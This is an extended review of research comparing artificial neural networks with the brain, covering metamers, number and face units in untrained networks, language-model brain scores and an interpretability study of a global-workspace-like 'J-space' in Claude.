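W_i is the share of the brain's response that lies along component i of the model's activity. E_i(p) is the fraction of this share that the regression fails to predict, and it shrinks faster for components with large variance. A network therefore predicts the brain's responses well if they lie along the network's highest-variance components. ED depends only on the variances, so two networks can have the same ED and very different prediction errors.

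The two studies disagree less than it seems. Both used monkey IT responses to 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds, apparently from the same recordings, so the brain data probably don't explain the different results. But Elmoznino and Bonner compared similar convolutional networks and averaged each feature over the image before measuring ED, while Canatar and colleagues included transformers and recurrent networks and didn't average. Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing ED across very different architectures, and their own correlation was weaker without averaging. High dimensionality therefore seems to help a network match the brain when the networks compared are otherwise similar, but it is a poor general measure of how brain-like a network is.

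The decomposition also shows that models with equal scores can have different kinds of error. A model with an error of 0.4 along one component has the same total error as a model with errors of 0.1 along each of four, even though it misses one component almost entirely instead of being slightly wrong about several. Canatar and colleagues found such a difference when they studied *adversarial training*, which exposes a network to small input changes designed to fool it. In V2, V4 and IT, a ResNet-50 trained this way had about the same total error as a standard one, but the error was concentrated in fewer components.

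Model rankings can change with the amount of training data. When p is small, the regression has learned little of the weak components, so a model whose useful information is in those components will score poorly. With more data, that model can overtake one that scored higher at first.

### Pictures that only the model recognises

Brain-Score and similar benchmarks use a fixed set of pictures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead generated new stimuli to find out which differences have little effect on each network's activity. Each of these stimuli, called a *model metamer*, produces almost the same activity in a network as a natural stimulus does, although the two may look or sound quite different.

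To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's response to a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image by gradient descent until the layer's response to it matched. They kept the result only if the two responses were much more alike than responses to random pairs of natural images, and the network gave both pictures the same label. In a network that processes its input in one direction, later layers can't recover a difference that an earlier layer has lost. If human vision ignores the same things as the network, people should recognise the metamer as the object in the photograph.

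People sorted photographs into 16 categories, along with metamers from ten networks trained to recognise objects. They recognised metamers from early layers fairly well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Recognition also declined with depth for metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words and from networks trained without labels. Some changes to architecture or training made the metamers easier to recognise, but late-layer metamers from every model remained much harder to recognise than natural stimuli.

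When the experiment took place, three of the first five visual networks ranked first, second and fourth on a neural prediction benchmark, so a high rank didn't prevent this failure. Some changes that improved the metamers also didn't improve prediction scores. This is probably because the benchmarks contain no metamers. Any map fitted to a late layer has to predict nearly the same brain response to a photograph of an object and to its noise-like metamer, because the layer's activity is nearly the same for both. That prediction is wrong, but the error can only be detected by measuring brain responses to both pictures.

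Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people failed on, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task.

### Prediction and controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that accurate predictions on photographs do not show which features those predictions depend on, and that networks account for very few findings from the psychology of vision. They think models should have to explain the results of experiments that change one variable at a time.

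Photographs create this problem because properties of the objects in them often occur together. Suppose a neuron responds only to round objects, and a model detects only smooth texture. If half the objects in a set are round, half are smooth, and the two properties agree in 90% of pictures, the model's output correlates with the neuron's response at 0.8. Testing on held-out pictures from the same set doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the correlation there is also 0.8. If an experimenter makes shape and texture vary independently, the correlation falls to zero.

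*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and a network learned to classify figures made of several parts. The network appeared to do as well as people until the experimenters rearranged the parts, for example by putting the upper part below the other. People then changed their classification, but the network did not, apparently because it had learned the parts, which were enough to classify the training examples, and not the relation between them.

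The journal published replies alongside the article. In one, Schrimpf and other researchers who build such models object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models of vision without offering alternatives, and that they avoid the public benchmarks on which anyone could compare models. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that high-capacity networks offer psychology a general framework for studying human cognition broadly as well as individual effects. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) mostly accepts the criticism. It says that networks often match human accuracy using very different strategies, and that this problem is getting worse as they grow larger and more accurate, but it proposes better data and learning algorithms rather than abandoning the networks.

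The lack of an alternative is a reasonable argument for continuing to use networks as models, but it doesn't answer the point about confounds, because a model can be the best available predictor for the wrong reasons. The request for public benchmarks is more useful and is compatible with what Bowers and colleagues want. A benchmark could include metamers, or pictures that separate shape from texture, and score a network on whether its responses change when people's do.

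### Controls for a similarity score

The controls a score needs depend on the claim. To claim that training made a network brain-like, researchers have to compare it with the same architecture at its random starting weights, because an untrained network can score surprisingly high. They also need several training runs, because two networks may differ by chance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses this design with 25 small language models, five for each of five collections of text or code, and includes models with random weights for reference.

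That study also removes the leading principal components before calculating RSA. If both a network and a brain area separate animals from objects much more strongly than they separate anything else, that distinction alone can produce a high score. A score that stays high after the removal is better evidence of a detailed match. Researchers can also compare the score with that of a false model that shares the suspected confound, as Beyh and colleagues did with their rotated brain geometry.

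A claim that one network is better than another requires testing both with the same held-out stimuli, noise ceiling and procedure for choosing a layer. The ranking should also hold across different amounts of training data and across scores that are sensitive to different properties, such as one that detects rotation and one that doesn't.

To claim that the network and the brain share a particular feature, researchers need stimuli that vary this feature independently of others. They need an intervention to claim that the network uses the shared representation. For example, they can remove the directions of activity that predict brain responses and compare how much task performance drops with how much it drops when they remove equally strong directions that don't predict them.

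## Brain resemblance in untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing from images or labels, so any brain-like feature it has must come from the architecture, the spread of the random weights, the test images or the measurement. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy is therefore the decisive test of claims about learning. Suppose the trained network predicts 50% of the variation in a brain area's responses and the untrained copy predicts 40%. Only 10 of the 50 percentage points required learning, although a reader who saw only the trained network's score might conclude that it had learned a lot about vision.

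A feature that exists before training can disappear during training and form again in other units. Finding it in both untrained and trained networks therefore shows that it doesn't require learning, but not that it stayed unchanged during training. To test this, researchers have to follow the same units through training from the same starting weights.

### Random weights and the visual cortex

In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (November 2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared untrained convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks. According to SciTechDaily, they built dozens of variants and compared the networks' responses to pictures of objects, people and animals with the brain activity of humans and monkeys that had seen the same pictures. Adding many more units to the transformers and fully connected networks made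 little difference, but similar changes to the convolutional networks made their activity more like the brain's.

ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that the best of these random networks came close to classic pretrained models. The best ones combined pooling, which reduced spatial dimensionality, with extra filters, which increased the number of features at each location.

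Although the network was untrained, the researchers still fitted a linear map from its units to the brain data, as brain predictivity requires. A larger network gives this map more units, which could raise the score by itself. But the other two families also got more units and their scores rose little, so the convolutional design must matter too.

### What a convolutional network has before training

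*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes local connections, weight sharing and a hierarchy of layers as built-in knowledge about the spatial structure of images. Pooling adds some tolerance to changes in position, because it replaces the activity at several neighbouring places with its average or maximum.

A small example shows how this helps even with random weights. Each of three images is a row of six pixels. A random filter slides along each row, multiplying one pixel by 0.5 and the next by −0.3. Negative results become zero, and pooling adds up the rest.

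| Image | Pixels | Pooled response |
|---|---|---|
| Thin bar on the left | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.5 |
| Thin bar on the right | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0.5 |
| Thick bar on the left | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.7 |

The response depends on the bar's thickness and not its position, even though the filter is random. Another random filter would give different numbers but would still respond equally to the two thin bars.

A fully connected unit has a separate random weight for every pixel, so its responses to the two thin bars are unrelated. In a very wide random layer of these units, the similarity between the responses to two images depends only on the images' overall strength and how far they overlap pixel by pixel. Adding units only makes the estimate of that overlap more precise. In a convolutional network, adding filters gives a better estimate of how similar the images' local patches are, which is more useful for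 recognising objects. An untrained transformer also shares weights between patches, but its attention usually starts out nearly even across the image, so it mixes distant patches as readily as neighbouring ones, which is probably why extra units helped it less.

The photographs shown to the networks also contribute to the resemblance. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined 20 convolutional networks with different random weights and found that some dimensions of activity appeared in all of them. Natural images share regularities that remain after the images pass through many different sets of random filters.

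### Units that prefer a number

Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, and progressively less to numbers further from it. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network they had trained to name objects in 1.2 million photographs. They showed it 336 images of between 1 and 30 dots, with seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles. One style held the total area and density of the dots constant, and another varied their shapes within an outline of constant size, so that these cues could not explain a response to number.

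A unit counted as number-selective if its activity differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01), with no significant effect of style or interaction between number and style. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Their tuning became broader for larger numbers, as it does in monkeys. The researchers then trained a small second network to judge from these units' activity whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can emerge as a by-product of exposure to natural images.

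Their study did not include an untrained network. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues tested one in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) and found number-selective units there too. According to *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an article in KAIST Breakthroughs, a magazine of the researchers' own institute, these units supported number comparison even when the total area or size of the dots pointed to the wrong answer.

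In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier conference abstract from the same group, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) made their "untrained" network by shuffling the weights of a trained one. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the learned mix of large and small weights, so it is a less complete control than drawing new random weights, as the 2021 study did.

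Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activity simply rises or falls as the number of dots increases. Such units are easy to get by chance. More dots usually mean more edges, which excite some random filters, while other filters respond more to an empty background. Adding a rising and a falling response can produce a peak in between, as in this invented case:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
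|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Falling unit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum minus 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The combined unit prefers four dots. If its random weight on the rising unit were twice as large, it would respond most to four and eight. Many random combinations therefore produce units with different preferences.

*A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* proposes a simpler way for a sense of number to arise, using a small network with centre-surround filters. Divisive normalisation divides each unit's activity by the activity around it, which can make the total response depend less on dot size and more on the number of dots.

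### Selecting units with a statistical test

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the 2019 result came from using too few images to test so many units. When they repeated the test on an object-trained network with 20 images per combination instead of seven, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%. With 80 images, it fell to zero. They also ran the original test on a network with random weights, and 12.8% of units passed, more than in the trained network. That share also fell quickly as they added images.

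If no unit responded to number, about 370 of the 37,632 units would still pass a 1% threshold by chance. Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many, so the large number of units does not explain the result by itself. Most of the units that passed probably did respond to the number of dots in those images.

The weaker part of the test is the requirement that style have no significant effect. With seven images per combination, a unit can easily pass because a real effect of style goes undetected, then fail when more images make the effect detectable. With enough images, even a unit strongly tuned to number would fail if it were very slightly sensitive to dot size. The share of units that pass therefore depends heavily on how many images are used, and neither 9.6% nor zero is a good estimate of how much the network represents number.

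The drop to zero is still informative, because units can pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, 68.4% of its units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination. The units in the object-trained network evidently depended more on the dots' appearance. Even training on number had a limited effect, since accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when dot size varied by 50% more than in training.

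The tuning curves have a similar weakness. The researchers grouped units by the number that excited them most, then averaged each group, so every average curve had to peak at its group's preferred number. The gradual decline on either side is more informative, but it could arise because images with similar numbers of dots look similar. Zhang and Wu obtained monkey-like curves from untrained networks using the same procedure.

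### Units that prefer faces

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face-selective units in AlexNet with random weights. They compared responses to faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, using a threshold of p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of units. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met the threshold. A single comparison at that threshold would produce about 43 false positives, including units that respond *less* to faces, so chance does not account for this result.

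The units also responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones or to images with only the texture of a face, and they preferred faces in picture sets that the researchers had not used to select the units. The number of these units stayed much the same when the researchers varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value.

A unit in a late layer responds to some arbitrary arrangement of light and dark across much of the image. Among tens of thousands of such arrangements, a few will suit faces, which have a simple and consistent layout. Others should suit other objects, and in one analysis 772 units preferred horns, compared with 465 for faces. Baek and colleagues also tested 1,000 object classes and found selective units for 39. Classes whose images produced more tightly clustered activity tended to have more units, with a correlation of 0.59. The random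 network therefore has many accidental templates rather than a specialisation for faces, and researchers find the ones that fit whichever category they test.

Baek and colleagues also report that the face units enable the network to detect faces. They trained a classifier on the units' responses to labelled pictures, and it did about as well with only the 465 face units as with the whole layer. But it did comparably well with units selective for other categories, so it did not need the face units. Ablation can't show that the untrained network uses these units, because the network has no learned task to disrupt. The classifier result shows only that another system could read the information from the units' responses.

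### Architecture, measurement or missing evidence

Bonner takes the convolutional result as evidence that architecture encodes knowledge about the visual world, and suggests in SciTechDaily that evolution may have arrived at a similar design for good reason. The other two families did not improve, which supports his view, as does some behavioural evidence. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* tested an untrained network on objects that shifted, rotated or changed size. The network's pattern of accuracy became more like that of rats from layer to layer. Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, found that architectures with built-in assumptions about vision were best at learning to tell large quantities from small ones, although even the strongest models failed when the test conditions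 differed from training.

The analogy with evolution is loose, because the design includes weight sharing, which xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls a crude approximation of how the visual system is laid out. Researchers can also fit an architecture to brain data. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the selected networks matched it better than pretrained classifiers did, on both regression and representational similarity. The brain data had therefore shaped these networks, even though their weights were untrained.

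Animal experiments haven't settled how much is innate either. Researchers had recorded adult-like number neurons in chicks, but according to *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, those chicks were already 8 to 12 days old and had seen plenty of objects, so they were not equivalent to an untrained network.

Another possibility is that the measures are too lenient. This seems the best explanation for the counts of number units, since the random network had more of them than the trained one. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, found units that "preferred" particular written digits in a small spiking network with random weights. These preferences are not evidence that the network knew what the digits mean. Unlike the responses of number neurons, those of the digit units did not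 decline gradually with numerical distance. Detailed tuning is therefore a better test than a count of selective units, though it still needs an untrained comparison.

Lenient scoring explains the convolutional result less completely, because the same kind of score distinguished between architectures. The score could still be too lenient to detect what training adds. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) write only that structure alone can help to explain the match. A random network that predicts brain activity well still can't name the objects in the pictures without a trained readout.

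Counting face units can miss some of what training adds. When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on photographs that included extra faces, the network had fewer face units than before training, but the remaining units were more selective and face detection improved. Training on photographs without recognisable faces made both selectivity and detection worse.

*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023) followed individual units through training. Before any training on number, the network had learned to recognise objects and already contained number-selective units. After that training, it named the number of dots with 99.6% accuracy, but only 2.9% of the original selective units in its top layer had kept their preferred number. Removing that 2.9% did not reduce accuracy, so the trained network's ability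 did not depend on the early units, even though they resembled number neurons.

Number units in an object-trained network can contribute to the judgements of a readout trained on them. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, removed the units that responded most to empty images and found that this particularly impaired judgements of zero. This is better evidence of a functional role than tuning alone, but it doesn't show that learning to recognise objects created the units.

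*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) combines these tests by comparing 20 trained AlexNets with untrained networks that had the same starting weights. It measures how well a simple classifier can read number from the networks' activity, including when number conflicts with other cues, and whether the result extends to a new range of numbers. It also includes networks trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which prevented them from learning the correct categories. If those networks improved as much as the normally trained ones, exposure to natural images would be enough for the improvement, even without correct labels.

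## Brain-like organisation in language models

Results from untrained networks complicate claims about language models as well as vision models. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted brain activity recorded while people read or listened to text. The best transformers predicted nearly all the variation in responses to sentences that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. They concluded that prediction probably shapes the brain's language network too. But some transformers with random weights also scored fairly well, which suggested that the architecture alone was somewhat brain-like.

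Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, concluded more cautiously from such results that the models' representations contain enough information to predict the responses of the brain's language network to new sentences. They don't claim a one-to-one correspondence between the models and the network.

### What the brain scores measure

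In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three datasets behind the 2021 result, focusing on one in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. Earlier studies had split the sentences into training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage often ended up in different sets. Scans taken close together look alike almost regardless of what the person is reading, because blood flow changes slowly and the signal drifts. If three sentences from a four-sentence passage are in the training set, the average of their scans will predict the scan for the fourth fairly well without any information about its words.

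Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that encoded only this closeness in time. It outperformed the language models on shuffled splits and accounted for most of the variation the models explained. They therefore switched to splits that keep neighbouring sentences together.

With the stricter splits, untrained models explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. This removes most of the reason to think that the transformer architecture is brain-like before training, at least on this dataset. Trained models did better, but sentence length, sentence position and *static word embeddings* could largely explain their scores too. A static embedding is a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every sentence. Feghhi and colleagues gave each pronoun the embedding of the noun it stood for. Word senses and sentence structure explained only a little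 more.

A language model can score highly even when it explains little that the simple features don't. In a hypothetical case, if the simple features predict 9% of the variation in a brain area, the language model predicts 10%, and both together predict 10.5%, then the model adds only 1.5 percentage points. The rest of its 10% is real predictive power, but a much simpler model would have supplied it. In 2025 Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the criticism, reporting that position and word rate (how many words a person hears or reads in a given time) could compete with trained models.

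Later studies suggest that the match between models and brains is real but is weaker evidence of shared computation than the early results implied. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), transformers predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, both in the classical language regions and well outside them. The layers' brain scores didn't follow a measure of how unexpected each word is, though one might expect them to if the match came from predicting words. They didn't follow a measure of how far each layer compresses its information either. The paper instead proposes that models and brains share stable associations between words and meanings, which fits the success of static embeddings. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) has the similarly sceptical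 subtitle "Prediction Scores Are Not Enough". However, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports a match that is specific to human language, so the flexibility of the comparison is unlikely to explain all of it.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers tried to test whether the match between language models and brain activity matters by training models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting the next word well on the same texts. These models became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the researchers conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A more modest reading is that models predict brain activity through their representations of word meanings, so training against the prediction damages those representations. This damage would make a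 model worse at language tasks whether or not similarity to the brain matters.

### Units that prefer sentences

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Schrimpf looked for a counterpart of the brain's language network in 18 language models, using a test from neuroscience that compares responses to sentences with responses to made-up words. They ranked each model's units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences, then ablated the top-ranked units, at most 1% of them. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, 1% is about 1,300 of 131,000 units.

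Ablating these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did. The ablation results show that the models use these units, which a brain score alone does not show.

Random units are a rather weak control, though, because units that respond strongly to sentences may be unusually active or influential in general, and removing any such unit could damage a model. Units that are just as active but don't respond selectively to sentences would be a better control. It is also hard to show that the damage is specific to language. People with severe damage to the language network can still do arithmetic, but a language model that can't understand a question will fail it whatever the subject.

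AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried tests that neuroscientists use to locate areas for reasoning and social understanding, and found specialised units for these in only some models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) followed this up in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. It compared the effect of ablating the selected units with that of ablating random units and units that were barely active during the task. Ablating the barely active units sometimes did more damage than ablating the selected ones, and the units selected for mathematics often mattered more for social tasks than those selected for social tasks. The result for language therefore doesn't show that the method finds specialised units in general.

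Even the language units are a network only in a loose sense, because without a supplied layout like TopoLM's they can't form a region.

### Lobes and a synergistic core

Other comparisons concern the model as a whole. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li, Eric Michaud and colleagues studied the features, or latents, that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's activity. They grouped latents that tended to be active in the same stretches of text, then tested whether latents in the same group also had similar directions in the model's activity. The agreement was much greater than random directions would produce. Latents for mathematics and code, for example, lay together in what the researchers call a "lobe", by analogy with the lobes of the brain.

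The random comparison rules out chance, but the result is still not very surprising. Latents for two programming languages make many of the same words likely to come next, so their directions are likely to be similar. "Near" means pointing in a similar direction, and no connection becomes longer or uses more resources when two related latents are far apart. The lobes therefore show that the model's features are organised by subject, but the need to limit wiring, which may have shaped the brain's layout, can't be the reason.

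Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured how parts of a model share information. Two parts are *redundant* if they carry the same information, and *synergistic* if together they carry information that neither has alone. For example, suppose two units switch on and off at random, and the outcome is "yes" only when exactly one of them is on. Knowing either unit alone gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, while knowing both gives 1 bit. If both units were copies of the outcome, each would give 1 bit, and the two together would still give 1 bit.

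Synergy was highest in the language models' middle layers, while the early and late layers were more redundant. Brains show a similar pattern, with relatively redundant areas close to the senses and muscles and more synergistic areas where information from many sources is combined. Models with random weights lacked this pattern, so training produced it. Ablating the synergistic parts changed the models' behaviour disproportionately.

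These are better controls than most studies of large-scale organisation have. Still, a model that takes in and produces words probably has to stay close to individual words in its first and last layers, so the middle layers are the obvious place to combine them. The brain similarly combines information between sensory input and muscle control, so a resemblance this broad doesn't require similar mechanisms.

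### Looking for a global workspace

In July 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious comparison, based on *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and act on it. The workspace can hold very little at once, so information competes to enter it.

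The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory in which neurons with long fibres, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, broadcast information. Their invited contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a signature called *ignition*, in which activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely about a quarter of a second after a noticeable stimulus. A stimulus too weak to notice causes only a local response that soon fades.

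Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that does the same job in Claude, Anthropic's language model. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each *token* (a word or part of a word), and each layer reads this list and adds to it. The researchers wanted to find the parts of this activity that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated

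J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the activity at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t alters h_final,t′. The average covers many token positions in 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's conversion from final activity to words gives one direction in activity for each word in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider", now or later.

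Averaging matters because a direction may promote a word in only one context. A direction that raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 0 in nine others averages 0.3, while one that raises it by 1 in all ten averages 1, so the method favours the second. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *J-lens*. The *J-space* consists of all activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can describe together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

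### Swapping and removing thoughts

The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's words, so the directions should influence what it reports. They also tested whether the model reasons with them. When asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens readout although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the activity along the "spider" direction with the same amount along the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

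Swapping the unspoken step, "spider", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer.

A further test gives the best evidence that the J-space is special. The researchers derived a representation of each unspoken step without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity over different texts that implied the same thing. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which carried about 10–15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the relevant J-space activity fixed.

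Other tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant information is there. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", Claude changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. As with the colour signals in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the information was present in the J-space, but Claude didn't use it for this task.

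In another experiment, Claude's estimate of how many characters a line contained entered the J-space only when Claude needed to report it or reason with it. Claude uses this estimate to break lines of text at the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, and swapping number directions did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the character count, numbers appeared and swapping them changed the answer.

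The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and judgements of grammar were almost unaffected. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

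The researchers tested swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as the capital or language of a country. Swapping the subject gave the right answer for the new subject in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers elsewhere or the J-lens doesn't capture its representation of them well.

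### The structural signatures

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space is built like a workspace, meaning that it occupies a distinct stage of processing, has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents. A transformer can broadcast both to later layers and to later tokens.

| Signature | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct stage | How focused and persistent the readouts are in each layer | Readouts with token positions shuffled, for persistence | Coherent content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth |
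| Limited capacity | How many J-lens directions help to describe the activity | Equally many random directions | Usually about 25 |
| Broadcast to later layers | How strongly the next layer amplifies a direction | Random directions and the outputs of single units | Up to about 10 times, against about 1 |
| Broadcast to later tokens | How strongly and faithfully attention components copy a direction | The same directions after a random rotation | A small set of components copies J-lens directions distinctly better |

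The researchers also tested the last result causally by adding a concept to Claude's internal activity and asking whether it had detected an inserted thought. Claude named the concept in 54% of trials normally, and in 9% after they switched off the 1% of attention components that best copied the J-space. Switching off random components in the same layers didn't reduce the rate.

Many of the directions describe the same thing, so a capacity of 25 is not directly comparable to the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. After Claude read a few animal names, its readout contained nearly all the animals on an 80-word list, including many it hadn't yet read. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of those already read across the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The limit therefore seems to apply to topics more than to words.

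Ignition is harder to establish. Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft didn't show it, so the researchers added an experiment in which they mixed the input representations of two countries in different proportions and put the mixture into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activity changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The basic measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it also helps check that the boundary at that depth isn't just an artefact of the lens.

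A sharp switch doesn't require competition for a workspace. Suppose each layer of an invented network changes a mixture x into 3x² − 2x³, which moves it slightly towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. A mixture of 0.55 becomes 0.57 after one layer and 0.98 after seven, while a mixture of 0.45 becomes 0.02 after seven. The network's response looks like a decision, even though it has no workspace, broadcast or capacity limit. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles ignition in the brain.

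### What the workspace result leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory describes. They haven't shown that Claude has separate, specialised processors competing for the workspace. Information also passes through Claude's layers in one direction, whereas in the brain recurrent loops sustain the workspace. They suggest that many layers could partly substitute for a loop, and Claude can also extend its reasoning by writing words and reading them back. They don't know what causes information to enter the J-space, or how early in training the J-space appears. It was present before the additional training that turned the model into an assistant, but a comparison that goes back only that far can't show how much of the structure came from learning.

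In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that Claude has some representations it can report and reason with, and they think the evidence for this is strong. The second is that these representations form a single connected stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what it affects. They find signs of this but aren't convinced. The third is that the stream has the structure the theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and they point out that neuroscientists dispute whether even the human brain has this structure.

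They also question the evidence for broadcasting. The J-lens selects directions that affect the model's later output, so these directions would probably also have large effects inside the model, perhaps by many unrelated routes. Comparing them with rotated directions doesn't remove this worry, because a random rotation destroys the relationship to later output that the lens selects for. The test that split each representation in two is more persuasive because the representations came from the model's activity alone, although the lens still determined where to split them.

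The lens is also limited to one direction per token, so "prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions in outside text that a model reads, appears only as two separate words. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. The true workspace, if there is one, may therefore overlap only partly with the J-space. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings in an open-weight model, so they are less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

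None of the experiments settles whether Claude has experiences. Philosophers separate *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, what it feels like to be in some state. Gurnee and colleagues studied the first and take no position on how it relates to the second. They found that removing J-space activity made Claude describe its own "stream of consciousness" in a flatter, more mechanical way, but the same happened when Claude described the feelings of an imagined person waiting for bad news. Removing this activity seems to affect language about experience in general, so the result can't show that Claude's descriptions of its own experience were accurate.

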